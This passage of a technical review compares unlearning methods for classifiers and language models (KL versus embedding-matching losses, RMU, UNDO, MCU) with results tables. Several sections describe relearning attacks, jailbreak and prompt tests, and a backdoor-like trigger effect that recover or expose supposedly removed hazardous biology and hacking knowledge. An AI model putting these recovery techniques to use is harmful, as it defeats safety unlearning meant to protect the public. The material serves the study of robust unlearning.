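Here x_q and x_f are the two examples' feature vectors, σ² is the noise in the labels, and C is the same for every retained example. If the vectors have length 1, error increases nine times as much on a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one as on a retained example with a cosine of 0.3.

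An anchor doesn't fully solve this. Dolgova and Stich also analysed a logistic regression that trains on random labels for the forget set and the usual targets for the whole retain set. In the limit of very weak weight decay, it agrees with the retrained model on every retained training example. It can still be wrong on a new example, to the extent that the example's features overlap with those of the forget set. The retained examples determine the model's behaviour only in the directions they cover, and the random labels influence the rest. The retained targets in this proof are soft labels that the original model fits exactly, so cross-entropy and KL have the same gradient and lead to the same errors on new examples.

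### Can better forget targets protect the neighbours?

Dolgova and Stich suggest replacing the random labels with a guess at what the retrained model would say. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by deleting half the photos of couches from a ResNet-56 classifier:

1. Average the embeddings of the deleted couches, and find the retained photos whose embeddings are closest to that average.
2. Train a much smaller network, ResNet-8, on those neighbours with their ordinary labels.
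3. Run this local teacher on the deleted couches, keep its three highest probabilities for each photo, and rescale them to add up to 100%.
4. Train the original classifier on these soft labels for the deleted couches and on the true labels for the retain set.

The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs:

| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
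| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 71.5% |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted photos changed the weights, misclassified a quarter of the retained couch photos. Its accuracy over the whole retain set was still 99.6%, compared with 99.9% for the retrained model, because couches make up only about 0.5% of that set. A 25-point drop among them lowers the average by roughly 0.13 points.

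The local teacher came much closer than random labels to the retrained model on the deleted and retained couches, in about a seventh of the time, but random labels were closer on new couches.

The choice of neighbours mattered mostly for the deleted photos. A teacher trained on random retained photos recognised only 0.3% of the deleted couches, while the local teacher recognised 47.9%, almost the same as the retrained model. Although the local teacher's training photos presumably included many of the retained couches, the random teacher's student got 97.6% of the retained couches right, slightly more than the local teacher's student. Something else in the method therefore seems to protect the retained couches, perhaps the soft labels, which don't change at every step as random labels do.

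Directly protecting classes closely related to the forgotten one can interfere with forgetting. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a two-stage method whose first stage holds the retain loss steady only for unrelated classes. When that stage also held it steady for related classes, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 subclass rose to 7.1% on training photos and 5.0% on test photos. A developer may have to let accuracy on related classes fall at first and restore it afterwards.

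A separate score for retained items similar to the forget set would at least show the damage to them. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports accuracy on those items and compares it with the retrained model's.

### Knowledge holes in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether unlearning damages replies to harmless requests that resemble the forget set in form. The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe questions about images, and the retain set consisted of science questions. The researchers extracted patterns from the unsafe answers, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and built harmless tasks that call for the same patterns. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 10.

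These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet is a general test of questions about images.

| Method | Retain loss | Unsafe requests that succeed | MM-Vet | Quality on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| KL minimisation | KL on outputs | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.85 |
| RMU | MSE on embeddings | 0% | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| SPAR | MSE on embeddings | 0% | 25.4 | 7.07 |

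Neither KL minimisation's anchor nor RMU's prevented damage to harmless answers. KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a KL anchor, hardly reduced the unsafe answers but still ruined many harmless ones. RMU's replies to the harmless tasks became almost useless, even though its MM-Vet score rose slightly.

SPAR, the remedy from You and colleagues, has the same kind of anchor as RMU, so something else must explain the difference. SPAR uses a frozen model trained on the retain set to find the strongest general patterns in the embeddings, and removes those patterns before applying the forget loss. It also trains the student to predict the ordinary words in the unsafe answers, with the important nouns masked and the image blank. Both steps protect the form of an answer while the forget loss targets its content.

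The remedy failed on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where unsafe requests succeeded 17.0% of the time before unlearning and 80.3% afterwards. You et al. think that the method treated this model's refusals as a general pattern and shielded them from the forget loss, and that the whole process then made its safety training easier to bypass. The model's high quality score of 7.16 does not make up for this loss of safety.

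### When a harmless question contains a forgotten word

A single word from the forget set can disturb an otherwise harmless question. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, made Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology and hacking, then gave it the general multiple-choice questions of MMLU. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The change made the test slightly easier for the original model, presumably because the new option was often absurd. Every unlearned model they tested got worse:

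| Method | Ordinary MMLU | With the word | With the word, after noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO, KL anchor | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO, MSE anchor | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO, KL anchor | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| DPO, MSE anchor | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO, KL anchor | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
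| SimNPO, MSE anchor | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |

The MSE anchors in the last six rows compare log-probabilities, so they provide little evidence about MSE on embeddings. On ordinary MMLU, their scores were within half a point of KL's. With the added word, MSE was far better for NPO and far worse for DPO, so neither loss seems to have a general advantage.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The forget loss teaches the model to connect words like "SARS-CoV-2" with a disrupted embedding, so these words cause the same disruption in any question that contains them. The longer RMU's target vector, the worse the model did on the altered questions, so lengthening the vector to forget more also makes the model more likely to fail on harmless questions that contain these words.

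Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little random noise to the original model's embeddings of the retained texts. The student's retain targets are then these noisy embeddings or the outputs that later layers compute from them. This improved every method by 3 to 31 points (last column). Dropout, a common way to add randomness to training, was less reliable. It restored NPO with the MSE anchor to 58.7%, but only because that model had kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge.

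It is unclear why the noise works for RMU. Fresh noise averages out under squared error, as do the changing random targets that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues tried, so any benefit has to come from the randomness of individual updates. The noise raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 0.5 to 3.3 points, so slightly weaker unlearning may explain part of the benefit, but the difference seems too small to explain the largest gains. The models trained with noise also relearned the hazardous material faster.

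### Retained nodes with deleted neighbours

In a graph, deleting one node changes the input for others. If Alice leaves a social network, the model has less information about Bob, and a retrained model might make a different prediction for him. An anchor that keeps Bob's prediction fixed would then prevent the unlearned model from matching the retrained one.

Ding and colleagues try to allow for this in MGU, their method for unlearning in graph networks. It runs the original model on the graph with and without the deleted items and measures how much each retained node's probabilities change. That determines the node's temperature in the KL retain loss:

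T_i = 1 + (T_max − 1) · σ( KL( p_i without deleted items || p_i with them ) )

Here p_i is the original model's output for node i, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The more the deletion affects a node, the higher its temperature. Ding and colleagues want affected nodes to learn from a softer version of the teacher's output, which contains more information about the relations between classes. They want unaffected nodes to have a temperature close to 1.

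The formula doesn't quite do that, because KL is never negative and σ(0) is 0.5, so with T_max = 7 even an unaffected node gets a temperature of 4. A higher temperature also doesn't simply loosen the anchor. The loss includes the usual factor of T², so raising the temperature makes the student match more of the original logits, including those of unlikely classes. For Bob, some of those logits may be ones that should change.

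MGU nevertheless did well on difficult deletions. Ding and colleagues deleted the 5% of nodes in Cora that the network had memorised most strongly, and scored each method by how closely its accuracy on deleted, retained and test nodes matched that of a retrained network. With a graph convolutional network, MGU scored 97.2 out of 100, compared with 65.8 for the best older method and 43.0 for Sinha and colleagues' distillation method. On the nodes that were easiest to unlearn, MGU scored 98.9, the same older method 88.4 and the distillation method 97.0.

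The retain loss contributed to this, though its exact share is uncertain. On hard deletions from the PubMed citation network, removing this distillation term lowered a graph attention network's score from 97.7 to 81.2, while removing the forget term lowered it to 88.2. Because the experiment removes the whole retain loss, it doesn't separate the benefit of giving each node its own temperature from that of having a KL anchor at all. Running MGU with the same temperature for every node would separate the two.

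## Does matching outputs or embeddings remove the knowledge itself?

Matching outputs or embeddings usually doesn't remove the knowledge if the student starts from the original model's weights. With either kind of loss, the student can stop giving the forgotten answers and still recover most of them after a little more training. When researchers changed only the starting weights, a randomly initialized student relearned the knowledge about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

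### How can a test find knowledge that a model doesn't show?

Suppose an unlearned model gives Hina Ameen's birthplace as Lahore, when the correct answer is Karachi. Its weights may contain nothing about her, or they may still link her to Karachi while something later in the network blocks the answer. The difference matters most when other people can download the weights, because they can remove the block by training the model further.

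A relearning test does this deliberately, with a retrained model as the control. Another control is to split the forget set into two parts that share little information, train on one, and test on the other. If training on one part brings back answers from the other, those answers were probably still in the weights.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings, without changing the model, to test whether they still separate the forgotten class from the rest. The probe needs labelled examples of that class, so it can also learn something the model didn't retain. Its accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a probe on a model retrained without that class.

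Tests that only change the prompt can miss much of the knowledge a model retains after unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a Yi-6B language model's accuracy on the forgotten material to almost 0%. Accuracy stayed near 0% with paraphrased questions, a standard jailbreak and worked examples in the prompt. Relearning raised it to 78.2%, 0.7 points below the original model's accuracy.

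### Copying a model that never learned Korean

Practical forget teachers are only stand-ins for the retrained model, so a poor teacher could be to blame when knowledge survives. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ruled this out by using a real retrained model, which they call the oracle, as the teacher. They did this for two tasks:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
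|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| To keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| To forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text, about 100 million tokens |
| Oracle's training data | The English half | The same mixture, with more English in place of multiplication and division |

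Two students learned to match the oracle's next-token probabilities using forward KL, one starting from the original model and the other from random weights. Both trained on the full data mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems, so they also learned how the oracle responds to material it hadn't learned. The KL divergence fell close to zero for both students.

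Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on the forget set for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates and took the best result for the attacker at each point on the curve.

The student that started from the original model relearned much faster than the other two models. In the early steps, its loss on Korean fell steeply and its accuracy on multiplication and division rose steeply. The curve for the student that started from random weights stayed close to the oracle's. The three models ranked in the same order at every learning rate.

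Both students had the same teacher, loss and data, so the starting weights must account for the difference. The oracle's output targets were at least as good as any that a practical forget teacher could have provided, but they weren't enough to remove Korean from a model that had learned it.

### Why can near-identical outputs come with different speeds of relearning?

KL constrains the network's final output, but many sets of weights can produce the same output. For example, a tiny network might output a · b, where a is the strength of a useful feature in an early layer and b is how much a later layer uses it. An output of 1 represents knowing the answer, and the oracle outputs 0.

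| Student | a | b | Output | Output after 10 steps of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From trained weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| From random weights | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |

Relearning here is gradient descent on ½(ab − 1)² with a learning rate of 0.1. Both students output exactly zero, so they match the oracle equally well. But the gradient on b is proportional to a, so it starts 100 times larger in the student that still has the feature. That student only has to reconnect the feature, whereas the other has to build it first.

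The loss does not require removing a. The gradient on a is proportional to b, so a stops changing once b reaches zero. In a real network, training on the retain data may even preserve the feature, because much of what a language model needs for Korean, such as tracking who did what in a sentence, is presumably also useful for English.

### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with ordinary unlearned models. They made these in three ways: gradient ascent with a retain term, KL towards equal probabilities for every token (which they call MaxEnt), and RMU, which pushes embeddings towards a random vector. They then trained a new, randomly initialized network on each unlearned model's outputs with forward KL.

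Every new student network relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from the student of the RMU model in arithmetic. Its teacher already balanced retention and forgetting poorly, solving only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems while still getting 6.8% of the forgotten ones right. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and the original model had scored about 87% on both.

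Training a new network costs about as much as retraining. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them, in a method called UNDO:

1. Unlearn with any standard method, which gives a model that suppresses the knowledge.
2. Make a student by shrinking that model's weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the student on the unlearned model's outputs with forward KL, until it regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has been through the pretraining data once.

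The second step is

student's weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise

This α is unrelated to the weight on a retain loss. The noise is the random values that a new network would start from. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is a new random network. Most experiments used β = 0.1, so the main effect was to shrink the weights. Changing β made little difference, and even shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could work.

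α therefore works as a dial. A higher setting does more damage, which takes more computation to repair and leaves less of the hidden knowledge. To score robustness, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the unlearned model and the oracle each student closed after relearning. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and α = 0.2 already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed 0.55 or more. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining requires somebody to sort all of it.

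On these small models, UNDO balanced ability and robustness better than the older methods in the comparison, including UnDIAL, which also distils from soft targets but doesn't damage the weights first.

The results for a realistic model are much less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous biology and hacking. This is how much general knowledge, measured by MMLU, the model had after distillation:

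| α | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the setting that worked well on the small models destroyed this one. At α = 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning with either a MaxEnt or an RMU teacher, but other methods did about as well after accounting for the loss of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, while α = 0.6 had needed 20% to 35% of the pretraining data in the small experiments. A company with the original data and enough computing power might do better, but this hasn't been shown.

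*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar idea, mixing trained weights with random initial ones to slow relearning.

### How much returns after embedding matching?

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, gave RMU the split version of the relearning test. They unlearned the whole forget set from Llama 3.1 8B, trained the result on 80% of it, and tested the other 20%:

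| Forget set | Original | After RMU | After relearning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Biosecurity | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |

The extra training didn't include the events being tested, so it can hardly have taught the model their years, and most of the dates must have survived RMU. A related method, MLP Breaking, trains the outputs of the MLP blocks to be orthogonal to their original values. It did no better overall. Accuracy rose from 27–30% after unlearning to 52–59% after relearning.

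*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) shows that the order of unlearning can matter even when the loss stays the same. With ordinary RMU, relearning either half of a set of hazardous questions raised accuracy on the other half to between 45% and 51%. The layered version first removes half A while keeping half B, then removes both. Relearning B raised accuracy on A to only 30% or 41%, depending on the form of the training material. Relearning A raised accuracy on B to 43% or 53%, so layering gave B little or no protection.

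RMU seems hard to get around by changing only the prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers from six kinds of unlearned model by only rewording the questions. On news articles they recovered 51% of the answers on average, but under 10% from the RMU model. On books the figures were 31% and 14%. This agrees with the earlier finding that prompt attacks get almost no useful gradient from an RMU model. RMU is much easier to get around for an attacker who can change the weights.

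Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their own variants of RMU may not truly erase knowledge and don't hold up against attempts to recover it.

### Why is a change to one layer so easy to undo?

When RMU unlearned Zephyr-7B, it trained parts of layers 5 to 7 and left the rest unchanged. Layers 1 to 4 therefore process a question about a virus exactly as before, and layers 8 and above can still turn a normal layer-7 embedding into the right answer. Even a perfect match to the random vector would remove the information only from the layer-7 embeddings and those computed from them. An attacker can recover the answer by stopping layers 5 to 7 from adding the random vector, without restoring any facts in the other layers.

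Applying MSE to every layer would leave fewer places where the knowledge could remain, since the early embeddings would also have targets. But those targets would cover only the texts in the forget set. The weights could still contain facts that other texts bring out, or features that can be quickly reconnected, like feature *a* in the tiny network.

Xiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation. The embeddings of forget texts vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along all the others. Unlearning mostly moves embeddings along the few large directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change in direction k that relearning reverses:

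share reversed ≈ 1 − exp( −c · σ_k² · T )

Here σ_k² is the variance of the embeddings in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change in a direction with variance 1, it reverses only 3% in a direction with variance 0.01.

Their remedy, MCU, removes the large directions before computing the forget loss, so training has to work on the small ones. Adding MCU to RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped much more when combined with CIR, an existing technique that filters the large directions out of the gradients. With MLP Breaking as the forget loss, MCU and CIR together reduced accuracy to 25.9%, and relearning raised it only to 31.6%. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.7%. A student that starts from trained weights can therefore still resist this test.

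*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) links the robustness of unlearning to its side effects. Across 50 runs, forgetting that happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived later fine-tuning, while forgetting after that point was usually reversible. One possible reason is that broad disruption to the model also disrupts its answers, and any further training repairs this general disruption first.

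Xiao and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Plain RMU raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 20% to 30% and was easy to reverse, while MLP Breaking with both remedies raised it by 0.1% on the cybersecurity task and was not easy to reverse. But on the dates, RMU with CIR raised the Wikipedia loss by 10%, and relearning still increased accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%.

### What do a classifier's inner layers still reveal?

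With a KL loss, an image classifier can pass the usual unlearning tests without any change to its embeddings. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) froze everything in a ResNet-18 except the output head, so the embeddings of the forgotten photos stayed exactly the same. They then trained the head with KL towards the original output with the forgotten class removed, the same kind of target that DELETE uses. This took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods they compared, this one came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack and second closest on output probabilities.

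To detect this, Jeon and colleagues estimate how much each layer reveals about whether a photo belongs to the forgotten class. They measure it as mutual information, which is zero if the embedding gives no clue. Write I_l for the value at layer l. Their Information Difference Index is

IDI = Σ_l ( I_l(unlearned) − I_l(retrained) ) / Σ_l ( I_l(original) − I_l(retrained) )

A score of 1 means the layers reveal as much as the original model's, a score of 0 means they reveal as much as the retrained model's, and a negative score means they reveal less than the retrained model's.

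| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent teacher | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The incompetent teacher and SCRUB both use KL on outputs, but they are at opposite ends of the scale on CIFAR-10, which may be because their targets differ. A student has to recognise aeroplanes to give flat probabilities for them and confident answers for everything else, so the incompetent teacher's targets encourage it to keep aeroplanes separate. SCRUB only pushes the student away from its old answer, so the embeddings of aeroplanes can mix with those of birds and ships, as they would in a retrained model. COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, first packs the embeddings of each retained class tightly together so that the forgotten photos fall into those clusters.

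Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and judged SCRUB more harshly. The table shows how many test photos of the forgotten classes a probe on the final embeddings classified correctly. The unlearned models themselves classified at most 5.5% of these photos correctly.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
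| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues list SCRUB among the methods that leave the forgotten class in the embeddings. This is fair for Tiny-ImageNet, but for the single classes the retrained model had a higher probe score than SCRUB. A network that has never seen an aeroplane still learns about wings, sky and metal from other photos, and a probe trained on many labelled aeroplanes can combine these features to recognise one. A high probe score by itself therefore isn't evidence of leftover knowledge.

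A probe is more informative when it is trained on less data. Jeon and colleagues trained a new output head as a probe on only 2% of the CIFAR-10 data. It recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class from the retrained model's embeddings, but more than 82% from the embeddings of the incompetent teacher's student.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports another test that separates the models well. It looks for a single linear map that turns an unlearned model's final embeddings back into the original model's. On handwritten digits, this recovered 97.1% accuracy on the forgotten digit from the original model, 58.6% from a retrained one and 92.0% from SCRUB. Simply refitting the last layer gave 97.5%, 95.3% and 97.2%, which hardly distinguishes them. (SCRUB hadn't finished forgetting in this experiment, since it still got 32% of the forgotten digits right before any recovery.)

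### Does the loss or the starting point matter more?

On present evidence, the starting weights matter more than the choice of loss. When Lee and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed the starting weights, the student went from relearning quickly to relearning like the oracle. Nobody has run the converse experiment, which would keep the starting weights and forget teacher fixed, change only the loss from KL on outputs to MSE on embeddings, and then test relearning.

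The closest evidence is an ablation in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han, 2024), in which a CIFAR-10 classifier was made to forget one class, starting from the original weights each time. One version used KL on the outputs, with the forgotten class removed from the target. Another used a loss that moves the embeddings of forgotten images into the main directions of the retained images' embeddings. A linear probe then recognised 71.1% of the forgotten class with KL and 69.6% with the embedding loss, compared with 92.9% for the original model and 65.4% for a retrained one. Both losses closed most of the gap between the original and retrained models, by similar amounts. However, the embedding loss wasn't MSE, and a probe doesn't measure how fast a model would relearn the class.

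Methods that start from trained weights can still resist relearning, as the combination of MCU and CIR showed. Models unlearned with SHRED, the forward-KL method of Hu and colleagues, also relearned much more slowly than those unlearned with NPO. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that relearning on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. These tests were milder than those of Lee and colleagues, who used millions of tokens, so the methods might not withstand a stronger attack.

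Which weights a method changes also seems to matter. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), resistance to relearning depends on whether the update changes weights that the forget set depends on and the retain set doesn't, not just on how far the weights move. The paper's score for this clearly separates selective edits from methods that change every weight a little, but it is much worse at ranking those methods against each other. Most of the KL and MSE methods in this comparison change many weights a little, so the score may not show which loss is better.

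The choice of loss could matter again when the student starts from random weights, because it then learns only what the loss transfers. KL transfers the teacher's outputs, from which unlearning has already removed most of the knowledge. MSE on every layer would also transfer the teacher's embeddings, including any traces of the forget set that do not appear in the outputs. KL does not act on those traces, which is a weakness when the student already has them but probably keeps them out of a new network.

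## What happens when the two losses are combined?

Two studies tested an output loss and an embedding loss separately and together, and in both, the combination came closer to the retrained model than either loss alone. Neither study used MSE on embeddings, and one didn't use KL either. No published unlearning experiment seems to have used the same teacher to compare KL on outputs, MSE on embeddings, and the two combined. Combining them makes most sense when one student can meet both targets. Otherwise the result is a compromise that depends on the weight given to each loss, and these weights are hard to set because the losses have different scales.

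### Four ways to combine them

- The student matches one teacher's outputs and embeddings on the same data. This is common in ordinary distillation, as *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes.
- One loss covers the forget set and the other covers the retain set. For example, a method could steer the embeddings of hazardous text, as RMU does, and use KL to keep the original outputs on Wikipedia text. The reverse is also possible.
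- The student trains with one loss first and the other afterwards.
- Both losses shape a small artificial dataset, and a new model trains on that.

Fang and colleagues rejected KL as a retain loss for KUDA because embeddings aren't probabilities. Their objection applies to KL between two embeddings, but a method can change layer 7 embeddings on the forget set and still compute KL between output probabilities on the retain set.

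### When can a student satisfy both losses?

If a student has a single teacher with the same architecture and all the student's weights can change, a perfect copy of the teacher brings both losses to zero. The two losses therefore share at least one solution.

MSE is stricter than KL. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that many different embeddings produce the same outputs, but MSE is zero only for the teacher's. Suppose a teacher's embedding is (2, 0). A student could swap the two entries of every embedding and the matching columns of its output head. Its outputs would match the teacher's, so KL would be zero, but its embedding would be (0, 2) and its MSE would be 4.

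This strictness adds no difficulty on the retain set at first, because the student starts as a copy of its teacher. It can make training much harder on the forget set, because the student has to learn an untrained teacher's arbitrary embeddings from scratch.

Losses with a common solution can still conflict during training. In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which the gradients of the output and embedding losses pointed in different directions. They avoided the problem by training most of the student on embeddings alone and only its last part on the labels. On three image datasets, this raised accuracy by up to 15% over standard methods. The method worked only with carefully chosen teacher layers, whereas the choice of layers hardly matters according to the full title of *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer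 Matching*. The output loss in that work may compensate for a poor choice.

Cooper and colleagues compressed models into students too small to copy their teachers exactly. An unlearning student is normally the same size as its teacher, so the two losses may interfere less on the retain set.

### What if the two targets conflict?

Suppose the final embedding of a BMW photo has two entries, and a frozen output head uses them unchanged as the logits for BMW and garbage truck. The KL target is 50% for each class. The MSE target is the embedding (2, 0), which this head turns into 88% for BMW, so no student can meet both targets.

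This can happen even with a single untrained teacher, because its head differs from the student's. If the student could change its head to match, that would solve the problem for this photo but probably ruin the student's performance on the retained ones.

The loss in this example is

Loss = KL(teacher || student) + λ · MSE

where λ is the weight on MSE. These are the embeddings that minimise it:

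| λ | Student's embedding | Probability of BMW | Remaining KL | Remaining MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (1.17, 0.83) | 58% | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (1.70, 0.30) | 80% | 0.23 | 0.091 |
| 10 | (1.96, 0.04) | 87% | 0.41 | 0.001 |

A developer who chose λ = 1 as a neutral setting would get a student that still predicts "BMW" with 80% confidence. Longer training wouldn't help, because the combined loss is already at its minimum.

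If the MSE target were (3, 3), the conflict would disappear, because the head turns that embedding into 50% for each class. The student would then reach the same embedding with any positive λ. A method can avoid the conflict by choosing the embedding target first, running it through the student's later layers and head, and using the result as the KL target. The MSE target then also minimizes KL, which puts extra weight on the errors that change the output.

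The terms also don't conflict in embedding directions that don't affect the output probabilities. If the embedding had a third entry to which the head gave zero weight, minimizing MSE could move that entry to any value without changing the probabilities. A classifier's final embedding usually has many such directions, and an embedding term could supplement KL most in them.

When the two losses apply to different data, their targets can't contradict each other as directly, but the model still uses the same weights for the forget and retain photos. Fang and colleagues argue that a coefficient on the retain loss can't resolve conflicts between the two gradients, because it changes a gradient's size but not its direction. Any part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient will still harm performance on the retain photos.

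Adding a retention loss can cancel the harmful part of a forgetting update. If forgetting pushes two weights by (1, −1) and retention pushes them by (0, 1), weighting the two terms equally produces (1, 0). But this only works if the weighting is right at that point in training. A retain loss that starts at zero can only repair damage that has already happened, whatever its weight. Fang and colleagues found that KUDA's gradient filter, which acts before each update, kept the two gradients nearly at right angles.

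### Why don't equal weights mean equal influence?

Forward KL limits the size of each example's gradient, while the MSE gradient grows with the distance between the two embeddings, and so with the size of the embeddings. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that Jensen-Shannon divergence has a lower limit than KL.

Take the two-class example again. The student now starts at (5, 0), while the targets are still 50% for KL and (2, 0) for MSE. Rescaling every embedding and dividing the head's weights by the same factor leaves all the outputs unchanged, but it changes the gradients on the embedding:

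| Scale of the embeddings | Length of KL gradient | Length of MSE gradient | MSE gradient ÷ KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 30 | 430 |

All three networks make the same predictions and have equal weights on the two losses. But KL has about 23 times as much influence as MSE in the first network, and MSE has 430 times as much influence as KL in the last.

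The right weight also depends on how MSE is defined, because some papers average the squared error over the entries of the embedding and others sum it. For Zephyr's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a weight of 1 on the sum is the same as a weight of 4,096 on the average. Published weights therefore don't carry over from one method to another. RMU used a weight of 1,200 for its retain term on Zephyr. Seo and colleagues used 0.1 for an embedding term and 0.01 for KL, and the graph method TCGU used between 50 and 200 for a feature term.

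Large embeddings can also make training unstable. Cooper and colleagues often saw unstable training in their students and suspect that the embedding loss had become too large. Their score for choosing teacher layers therefore penalises layers whose embeddings are longer than necessary.

A common remedy is to rescale both embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. The summed squared error is then 2 · (1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so it can't exceed 4. If the original embeddings become ten times longer, the gradient of this loss becomes ten times smaller, just as the KL gradient does in the table, so the balance between the two losses no longer depends on the embeddings' length.

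Normalising the embeddings discards their lengths, which can matter. The embeddings (2, 0) and (4, 0) point in the same direction, but the head in the example turns them into 88% and 98%. KL on the outputs would penalise that difference, so the two losses complement each other here. Dividing the squared error by the average squared length of the teacher's embeddings also fixes the balance, and it keeps the information about length.

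A developer could instead measure both gradients on a few batches and choose a weight that gives the desired ratio. If one term is a retain loss that starts at zero, the developer has to train the student briefly before measuring. They also need to repeat the measurement during training, because the gradients shrink at different rates.

Fang and colleagues added KUDA's two terms without a weight, but they still had to tune β, which controls how strongly the method forgets, and τ, which controls how much the gradient filter lets through. They first set β to 0.1, which makes the method forget too much, and lowered τ until a combined forgetting score dropped below 0.9. Then they chose a slightly larger τ and tried β at 0.1, 1 and 2. These two short searches take less compute than trying every combination.

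### Dimensional alignment: does each term help?

The clearest ablation is the one by Seo and colleagues from 2024. Their method starts from an observation about a classifier that had learned nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It placed photos of the tenth class among the classes they resembled. After training on the tenth class, it moved them into a cluster of their own. Unlearning should reverse this, so the embedding term pulls the forgotten photos back into the space that the retained photos occupy. They measure this with

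DA = ‖ F Fᵀ U Uᵀ ‖ / ‖ F Fᵀ ‖

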